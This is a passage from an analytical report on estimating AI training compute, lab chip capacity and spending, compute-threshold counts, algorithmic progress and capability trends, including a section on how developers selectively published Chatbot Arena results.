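The assumption of independence is often doubtful. If an analyst took both numbers from the same rumour about a company's ambitions, both could easily be too high, and the combined factor would be closer to 9. The errors can also partly cancel when the analyst is fairly sure of the total compute but unsure how the company divided it between a larger model and more data, because a parameter count that is too high then goes with a token count that is too low.

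Denain and Wu handle this problem by simulation. They repeat the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing random values for utilisation, the rental price of chips and any missing operation counts. Within each draw, they use the same price and utilisation for every model, because they think both mostly reflect market conditions at the time. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low errors would have cancelled out, and the totals would have looked more precise than they are.

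### From power and chips to a company's capacity

Analysts who know nothing about a particular run can still estimate how many chips a company has. A data centre's power supply is a good basis for the estimate because it is hard to hide and appears in permits and company statements. Epoch's documentation gives 700 watts for an H100 chip, multiplies this by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, and, for 2025, adds 8 percent for cooling and other building needs. By this method, the 20,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 27.5 megawatts. An analyst who found a facility drawing that much power could estimate that it held roughly 20,000 chips, but would still have to find out how long they ran and for what.

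Analysts have the best data for OpenAI, the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its electrical power capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch converts these figures into H100-equivalents. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including the server and other computing equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the peak speed. With 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI would have had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s, or about 2.3 million if all were GB200s.

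To choose a point between these, Epoch assumes that OpenAI's new chips in each year resembled Nvidia's sales at about that time, allowing for a delay in installation. The central estimate is 1.74 million. Epoch also puts the chance that OpenAI's figures included power for cooling, which would leave less for computing, at 10 percent.

Evidence on the other labs is weaker, as Epoch AI's intervals from September 2026 suggest.

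| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own statements about power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips, and a judgement about DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic, and Amazon's data centres |
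| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a judgement about the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Estimates for its data centres in Memphis |

SpaceXAI, the former xAI, has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two data centres that analysts know well. Google and Meta are harder to estimate because the parent company's chips also run advertising systems, recommendations and, at Google, a cloud business. Epoch estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had about 69 percent of them running. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served the cloud business. Epoch judged that DeepMind used about 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other, or 46 percent overall. Multiplying Google's chip total by the share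 running and by DeepMind's share gives the 1.58 million in the table. Epoch says its estimate of DeepMind's share involves "significant guesswork" and calls its equivalent figure for Meta "vibe-sy".

The figure for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch gave OpenAI's number a wide margin of error because it came from a competitor. Amazon's data centres offer some support for it. Epoch estimates that one campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. Anthropic also rented many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above one million is plausible.

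Analysts can estimate the world's total computing power from chip sales if they weight each chip by its speed. Broadcom, which produces Google's custom chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power of the shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

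To estimate each lab's share, analysts also need to know how many of the chips sold are already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. Under these assumptions, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had roughly 20 to 30 percent of the running total. Adding Google and Meta brings the sum of the table's central estimates to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of 16 million or about half of 12 million, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch states that the five labs probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Their share is well below half with a delay of one quarter, but only narrowly below half, if at all, with a delay of two.

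H100-equivalents are only a rough measure of useful work because they compare chips' peak speeds. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips had improved more at this kind of work than their peak speeds suggest. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on the same kind of work, so a lab that replaced its older chips could have gained more capacity for it than the lab's total in H100-equivalents implies.

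A company's total computing capacity sets a very high upper limit on the size of a single model. If OpenAI had used all the chips it had in late 2025 for one 90-day training run, with 16-bit numbers and 35 percent utilisation, the run would have used about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about nine times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in its overview. But OpenAI also had to serve around a billion users and run experiments on the same chips. Epoch notes that a lab with one million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs of GPT-4's size at once.

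### From company accounts to research and final runs

Analysts can also estimate a company's total compute from its spending. The spending figures for 2024 and 2025 in the table come mostly from press reports that Epoch has collected. Anthropic's figures for 2026 come from the documents it filed before its stock-market listing.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | |
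| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | |
| All of 2026 | | About $50 billion planned |

Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending has been growing by a factor of about 4 per year and OpenAI's by about 3.

Analysts can estimate how many chips a company uses from its spending and the chips' rental price. Epoch AI did this for Anthropic at the end of 2024 because it had no power figure. It drew a curve through the spending totals for 2024 and 2025, which gave a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. It then assumed that Anthropic paid $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent, or about $17,000 a year. At that price, the spending rate would pay for about 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

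Prices have since become harder to guess. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5 billion of short-term commitments. Anthropic paid much more for this short-term computing power than it would have under multi-year contracts. Compute took 58 percent of its revenue, up from 48 percent the quarter before, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss. Part of the rise in spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more computing, so an analyst who applied the 2024 price to the 2026 bill would overestimate the number of chips.

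OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills don't cover quite the same things either. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon sell access to both companies' models. Anthropic counts all of the revenue from these sales and pays for the chips involved, so its costs include that compute. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only a fifth of the revenue from such sales and didn't pay for the chips. Epoch follows each company's practice, and estimates that this choice could change a lab's total by 10 to 25 percent.

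Only part of the compute a company pays for goes into developing models. Denain and Wu estimated how much of that part went into final training runs at MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research spending. They took the operation counts of each company's released models from Epoch's database, converted them into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on H800 chips, at 25 percent utilisation, would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Across their ranges for utilisation and price, the same model could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They compared the total for models released in a given period with research spending from a quarter earlier, because companies pay for the work before they release the model.

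| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, but that is too low because the total still includes the research spending behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its filing lists the fees it paid to outside computing suppliers but does not separately report research spending on its own hardware.

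All three shares measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of actual operations. Experiments fail, wait for one another and leave chips idle, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. If utilisation were 35 percent in final runs and 15 percent in everything else, a company that spent a tenth of its research budget on final runs would perform about a fifth of its operations in them. Even so, these three companies appear to spend most of the money on other work. This is less certain for the frontier labs of 2026, since the OpenAI estimate is two years old and reinforcement learning may have changed the balance.

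These ratios are too imprecise to give the compute of a single model. Suppose that Anthropic spent half of its $9.9 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, and between 10 and 23 percent of that half on final training runs. With Denain and Wu's ranges for price and pretraining utilisation, the money for final runs would buy between 9 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true range is wider, because nobody outside the company knows whether half is the right share, and reinforcement learning would lower the utilisation. The analyst would then have to divide the total among an unknown number of models, some of which Anthropic may never release, and the accounts could be the same for one very large model as for ten smaller ones.

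### Estimates that later figures have tested

Anthropic's filing allows an unusually clean check of earlier reports about its compute spending. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited reports that this spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, for a half-year total of $9 billion. The filing gave $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so the earlier total was only 0.6 percent too high. The close match is evidence that the reports were reliable, but it is a weak test of outside estimation, because the reporters had probably seen or heard the company's own numbers and nobody had to calculate them from chips or prices.

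OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 allow a rougher comparison. They became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, not a filing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that they show costs of $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. That would be nearly $17 billion, compared with the $16.3 billion that Epoch uses for cloud computing. The match may be partly luck, since Microsoft's share could include payments for other things and OpenAI also rented chips from other companies.

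OpenAI's power disclosures allow a better test of the conversion from money to chips. Epoch AI estimated the company's computing capacity from both spending and electrical power. For the end of 2025, the spending estimate was 1.64 million H100-equivalents and the power estimate was 1.74 million, about 6 percent more. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate was 506,000, which was 32 percent higher than the power estimate of 384,000. Epoch trusts the power estimates more because estimating capacity on a given date from spending requires it to guess how spending rose within each year. Since the spending estimate was higher than the power estimate for 2024 but lower for 2025, it implies slower growth during 2025, 3.2-fold rather than 4.5-fold.

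The same two kinds of evidence are less consistent for Anthropic. Its reported cloud bill in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, but according to OpenAI's memo, it had about 74 percent as much power at the end of the year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or that the two figures may use different definitions of compute. None of these explanations has been confirmed, and the spending totals in the stock-market filing are not enough to test them.

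These checks all concern whole companies. For individual frontier models, the nearest equivalent is Sam McCandlish's remark that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. If an analyst had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of those models, the estimate would be at least three times too high, but the analyst could not tell from the remark exactly how far off it was.

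## How do missing compute figures distort trends?

Analysts can estimate a trend well from inaccurate data if the errors are random and the data cover a long period, but many of the errors in AI compute data aren't random. Companies withhold figures for particular kinds of models, and analysts fill some of the gaps with methods that tend to err in one direction. These errors also affect estimates of algorithmic progress, because analysts often calculate it as the gain in capability that compute doesn't explain.

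### The distortions and their directions

If outsiders lack compute figures for the largest models, they underestimate the frontier, but their estimate of its growth may still be right. If the largest model with a known figure had always been a year behind the actual largest model, the estimates would be too low by a similar factor each year and the slope would be correct. Measured growth is too low when secrecy increases during the period, because the early data are complete and the later data are not. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Ritchie found almost no figures for the leading models of the past year.

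Missing figures can also lead analysts to overestimate how much compute a leading model needs, if the known models are mostly the ones that used a lot of it. A company with an enormous data centre may be glad to advertise the size of its training run, while a company that got good results with little compute may prefer not to reveal it. xAI and Elon Musk disclosed enough about Grok-3 for Epoch AI to label its estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP "high-precision". Anthropic disclosed much less, and it has twice told outsiders that their estimates were too high. Willison (2025) recorded its correction that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, and in December 2026 Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated most of that year's models.

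Random errors in compute estimates mostly cancel out in a long trend, but they inflate the highest estimates. Suppose that five models used the same compute and that each estimate could be off by a factor of 3, the margin for Epoch's "confident" label. The highest of the five estimates will typically be about twice the true value, or about five times the true value if the estimates could be off by a factor of 10. A chart of the largest known runs could therefore more than double because the estimates had become less accurate.

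Training compute estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be too high for newer, more efficient models, which makes compute growth look too fast and algorithmic progress too slow. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use benchmark scores to estimate compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation before answering, so their scores may relate differently to training compute. These exclusions avoid one source of error but leave more of the newest models without compute figures.

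Changes in what compute figures count can look like growth. If older figures cover only pretraining and newer ones include reinforcement learning, the later points are too high relative to the earlier ones. Including experiments would have a bigger effect, because final runs took only 10 to 23 percent of research and development compute spending in Denain and Wu's comparison. A series that switched from final runs to all such spending would jump four- to tenfold. Figures can also understate growth. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in backslashN's thread, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining existing models. A company that counted only the additional training would report too little compute for the newer model.

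Epoch's rules for notable models mainly affect averages. Small models often qualify late, while the largest usually qualify at once, so average compute appears to grow too fast until Epoch adds the missing small models from the most recent year. Late news of a very large model has the opposite effect, because analysts put the record too low until they learn of it. The effect of the million-dollar rule also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, so a training run has to be larger each year to cost a million dollars.

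### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose the compute of the largest training run grows exactly 5× a year. Outsiders know the true figures in years 0 and 1. From year 2, the leading companies stop disclosing them, and outsiders see figures only for models that are one year behind.

| Year | True frontier (10²⁵ FLOP) | Largest run outsiders know of (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
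| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 125 | 25 |

To estimate the growth rate, an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of the recorded values. In base 5, these logarithms are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The best-fitting line rises by 0.6 a year, so the estimated growth rate is 5^0.6, or about 2.6× a year. This is about half the true rate, even though every recorded figure is accurate.

If the delay stayed at one year, the error would shrink as more data accumulated. With ten years of data, the same fit would give about 4.3× a year, because most of the points would lie on a line with the correct slope. If the delay kept growing, the estimate would stay too low.

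The analyst now wants to know how much of the progress came from better algorithms. Suppose that capability rises as fast as it would have if compute had grown 10× a year with no change in methods. Dividing that rate by compute growth gives the contribution of algorithms:

truth: 10 ÷ 5 = 2× a year

analyst: 10 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 3.8× a year

On a logarithmic scale, compute really accounts for 70 percent of the progress, but the analyst credits it with only 42 percent.

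This mistake does no harm while both inputs keep growing at their old rates, since the analyst correctly expects 10× a year in total. But if shortages of chips and electricity stopped compute growth after year 3, algorithms alone would provide the equivalent of 8 times as much compute over the next three years, while the analyst would forecast 55 times as much. Bachler and two co-authors want the companies to publish their figures so that forecasters can tell how much such limits would slow progress. A government that trusted the analyst's split would underestimate how much restricting chips could slow progress.

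Overestimating compute growth leads to the opposite mistake, which McCandlish argues outsiders have made. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him saying that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that progress could accelerate even without much larger training runs as AI takes on more of the research. Anthropic has the data to support the first claim, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to calculate how much of the gain came from algorithms.

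Noisy compute figures can distort the split between compute and algorithmic progress even when no figures are missing. An analyst can fit capability to both compute and release date, then treat the effect of the date as algorithmic progress. Random errors in the compute figures weaken the measured link between compute and capability, so the fit attributes some of compute's effect to the date.

In the invented example, suppose the estimation errors vary as much as the true differences in compute between models of the same age. The fit would then halve the apparent effect of each doubling of compute. Matching the real algorithmic gain would take twice as many doublings, so 2× would become 4×. The analyst would also attribute to algorithms the half of compute's contribution that the fit had missed, which would multiply the estimate by 5. The estimate of algorithmic progress would be 20× a year,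 ten times the true rate.

### Published estimates of compute growth and algorithmic progress

The latest estimate of compute growth is Epoch AI's 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. It covers the top five language models by training compute, so it leaves out any model without a compute figure, even one that belongs in the top five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives about 5× a year for the most compute-intensive models and calculates that, if the trend continued, such models would use roughly 3,000 times today's compute by 2030.

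Epoch updated its page in November 2026, but the figure is mostly evidence about earlier years. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If the largest run had grown 5× a year since then, it would be about 5 × 10²⁷ in December 2026, and no developer has reported a run of that size.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three earlier figures that roughly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or 2.8× a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues got about 3× from the falling prices of open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute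 (MIRI), give two other estimates by comparing training compute directly with capability.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Method | Models without compute figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 3× | Divide the fall in open models' prices at a given capability by the fall in hardware prices | No effect, because the method uses prices |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2× to 400×, median about 10× | Put models on one capability scale and compare their training compute | Left out |
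| MIRI | 16× to 60× | For each capability level, track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it | Left out; the other figures are Epoch's estimates |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its direct estimates as unreliable, and their range, from 2× to 400×, is too wide to support many conclusions. The range includes the 20× that noise alone produced in the invented example.

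MIRI's estimate measures catch-up, or how quickly later developers reach an existing level of capability with less compute. Catch-up can be much faster than improvement in the best methods, because if the first model at some level was inefficient, the next ones can use far less compute without any new discovery. MIRI's method depends heavily on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-3, which have unusually good compute figures but which many researchers consider inefficient for their time. A more efficient closed model may have reached the same level with less compute, but it can't be used as the starting point if its developer never disclosed how much it used. In that case, the missing figure would make catch-up look too fast.

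Noise has a similar effect on this method. The lowest compute estimate for a level is often too low, and it tends to fall as more models reach that level, even if methods haven't improved.

Even perfect data may not allow a cleaner split between the gains from compute and the gains from better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses the gain from a better method as a single factor, but that factor can depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this with small language models. An earlier estimate put efficiency gains at 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7× a year. At the performance level of a model trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the tested improvements combined gave a gain of only about 7.9×.

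Most of the gain at larger scales came from two changes. The switch from LSTMs, an older design, to Transformers accounted for 72 percent of the measured gain at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale. A better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the rest. Some of the measured algorithmic progress therefore appeared only because developers also used more compute. In the invented example, algorithmic progress could fall below 2× a year if compute stopped growing.

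Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this effect is probably small in the companies' own measurements. Davidson guesses that they test new methods every few months, so training scale changes little between tests. The effect is a bigger problem for outsiders who compare models several years apart. Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would show how large it is.

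The available estimates for 2026 models are mostly guesses. Nesov studied the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published and guessed that new methods introduced that year helped about as much as tripling pretraining compute would. Nobody outside the companies can check that guess without knowing how much compute the models used.

### Did the largest training runs stop growing?

In late 2024, news reports claimed that larger pretraining runs no longer improved models enough to justify their cost. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many users in February 2025, and GPT-5 followed that summer with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch's estimate. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

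Josh You of Epoch offered a different explanation in the article: OpenAI didn't have enough chips. He estimated that it had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000, probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit around half its chips for three months while it also served customers and ran experiments. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model was a cheaper way to improve its models. He expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

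In a September 2025 analysis listed in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without publishing its compute, so outsiders still can't tell whether the prediction was right.

Evidence from Anthropic is just as hard to interpret. McCandlish's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models is less than a quarter of Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, a model from February 2025, but Anthropic's strongest models may have exceeded that limit. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the unusually large jump in capability with Claude Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. The jump might also have been the start of faster progress from AI-assisted research. An analyst who knew the training compute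 of Mythos and its predecessor could judge between these explanations much better.

The shortage of chips no longer rules out a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 35 percent utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, it could do 10²⁷ FLOP in about 22 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would match the long-term trend, would take about 110 days. A company could have done the larger run in 2026, but it would have been a major commitment even for the owner of the largest data centre.

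Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, will use only 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Before McCandlish's remark, Nesov had expected 6 × 10²⁷, but that figure assumed 8-bit numbers, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The evidence suggests that the largest runs have grown more slowly than 5× a year since mid-2025. It doesn't show that they have stopped growing, since a single undisclosed run could have set a new record.

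### Counting models above a threshold

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, so governments need to know how many models exceed it. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP extends to about mid-2025 and contains 33 models. To find them, staff reviewed models released by companies with enough hardware, models with high scores on public leaderboards, and large models that many people had downloaded. They also listed 22 models that they believed were below the threshold but couldn't confidently exclude.

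Only 9 of the 33 models on Epoch's list have compute estimates that Epoch labels "high-precision". Another 14 are "low-precision" and 10 are "speculative". Eight of the speculative entries, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so small errors could change the count of models above the 10²⁵ threshold. For one of them, Inflection-2.5, the developer's remarks implied 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Epoch raised the figure to 10²⁵ because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

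Epoch tested its benchmark method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10²⁴, and 2.0 × 10²⁵ for a Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10²⁴. Both models would have been wrongly counted as above the threshold.

Errors like these tend to raise the count, because there are usually more models just below a high threshold than just above it. But compute estimates based on benchmarks can also be too low when a large model performs badly. The method gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, although Epoch's notes on another model describe both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 as "next-generation" in scale.

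There is even less evidence for counts above 10²⁶. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates that high on the list, and the Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ is speculative. Epoch's notes give a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4, so it may fall below the threshold. Grok 4 came out too late for the list.

In May 2025, Epoch projected how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The median projection extrapolated existing trends, and two other scenarios assumed much lower or higher investment and different numbers of models.

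| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The first of these dates is less than a month away, but analysts can't tell which scenario is closest. McCandlish's remark about Anthropic's models favours the lower numbers. Epoch's projections cover only models whose compute outsiders can estimate, so a low count in its database could mean that companies trained fewer large models than expected or disclosed less about them.

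Counts at lower thresholds depend more on the notability rules. When Epoch made its projections, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had specific compute estimates. Versions built from the same training run also count as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, are a single entry. A regulator that counted each version separately would get a higher total.

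### How well the trends survive missing data

The case for trusting the 5× figure rests on the size of total growth since 2020, which Epoch puts at about 10,000-fold. Over six years, a threefold error in the final value would change the annual rate by only about 20 percent, so true growth of 5× would appear as 4.2× to 6×. Even a tenfold error would give 3.4× to 7.3×. Over a single year, however, a threefold error could make 5× look like 1.7× or 15×. Missing figures therefore distort the long-term average much less than they distort estimates of whether growth has recently slowed.

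Epoch also checked how much missing compute figures affected its projections of model counts. Extrapolating from only the models with known compute gave 61 notable models in 2025 and 140 in 2030, while including those without compute figures gave 88 and 155. The 2030 gap is small compared with the differences between Epoch's scenarios, which is reassuring about the total number of models, but the check doesn't test whether the missing ones were unusually large. Epoch reports that its method predicted past counts fairly well up to five years ahead. That test could use only models whose compute was known or estimated, so it can't show how well the method works when the leading companies withhold their figures.

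Data on chips and buildings provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year. Epoch also found that frontier training runs had become about 1.4× longer each year since 2020. If the largest run used all of the largest data centre, the two trends together would allow its compute to grow about 4.6× a year, within Epoch's interval of 4× to 6×. Runs probably can't keep getting longer for much more time, because Epoch estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile and that the trend would reach this limit around 2027.

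The world's total computing capacity has also grown more slowly than frontier training compute. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. Frontier training compute can grow 5× a year for a time if companies give their largest runs a bigger share of the chips or train for longer. These checks show that companies could have kept up the trend, but they may instead have used their larger data centres to serve more customers or run more experiments.

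Missing compute figures leave fewer independent checks on estimates of algorithmic progress. The price-based estimate of about 3× a year doesn't need training figures, but prices mainly reflect the cost of running a model, and developers can make a model cheaper to run without reducing the compute needed to train it. Analysts could test the other methods on older, better-documented models by hiding the compute figures of the leading closed ones and seeing how much the estimate changes.

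## Do released models show how fast capability is rising?

Analysts can measure capability without compute figures, because anyone with access to a released model can test it. Over several years, the scores of released models show the trend well. They are less reliable for the most recent year, because companies now work with stronger models that outsiders can't test. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best evidence of how much including those models would change the trend, although Anthropic kept much of what METR saw out of the published version.

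### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by explaining each benchmark score with three numbers: the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and the benchmark's slope a, which is larger when it separates strong models from weak ones more sharply.

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Psychologists developed this approach, known as item response theory, to compare people who had taken different exams. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores in the database at once. According to the third-party notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, any subset of the benchmarks is enough to estimate a model's capability. The formula does not determine the units, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released about 14 months later, at 150.

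On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 on the index should get half the marks, while models at 160, 180 and 190 should get about 73, 95 and 98 percent. Ten index points therefore add 23 percentage points to the score in the middle of the range but only 3 near the top. If one question in a hundred had a wrong answer key, a strong model's estimated capability could be two or three index points too low. Epoch therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests, which are becoming difficult to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's own tests that public models are getting harder to measure.

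An estimate of a single model's capability is imprecise even when it draws on many benchmarks. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 a year later. At that pace of 20 points a year, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro covers about four months of progress.

A claim that capability is rising faster compares the points gained in two periods, so it assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability at 170 as at 130. The tests can't establish that, even if the scores are accurate. Whether capability appears to be accelerating therefore depends partly on the curve the analyst chose.

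With that caveat, public data show an early acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding on four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. On three measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast as the line for earlier ones. The fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

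The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can train on similar tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests are a poor guide to research work. ECI-derived estimates of the longest task a model can finish 80% of the time were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that the ratio has been rising.

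### What outsiders cannot score

Epoch can add a model to the index only when someone has published scores for it. An internal model therefore enters the public record when it is released, if it ever is, rather than when the company's staff start using it. If every model waited three months, the public trend would run three months late but have the right slope. But if the wait grew each year, or if companies withheld more of their best models, the trend would also be too flat.

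A company may also train several variants of a model and publish scores for only one. Or it may finish a training run, find the result disappointing and never mention it. The public record then contains only the successes, and a trend line fitted to them can't show how often progress stalled.

The best-documented case of selective scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could privately test many unreleased variants on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI models had received an estimated 19.2 and 20.4 percent of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. Developers can train on this data, so the imbalance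 helped those already at the top.

Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even when every variant is equally good. If 27 identical models each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest would typically be about 20 points too high. The site's operator, LMArena, replied that any developer could submit models for private testing and that it had published this policy a year earlier. It also argued that new votes after release would soon remove the effect of a lucky result. This is a good answer to the problem of luck, but it doesn't address a developer that tunes one variant to please the site's voters and releases a different one. Meta had done roughly this with Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental chat version had placed second, but the version that people could download placed about 32nd when LMArena added it.

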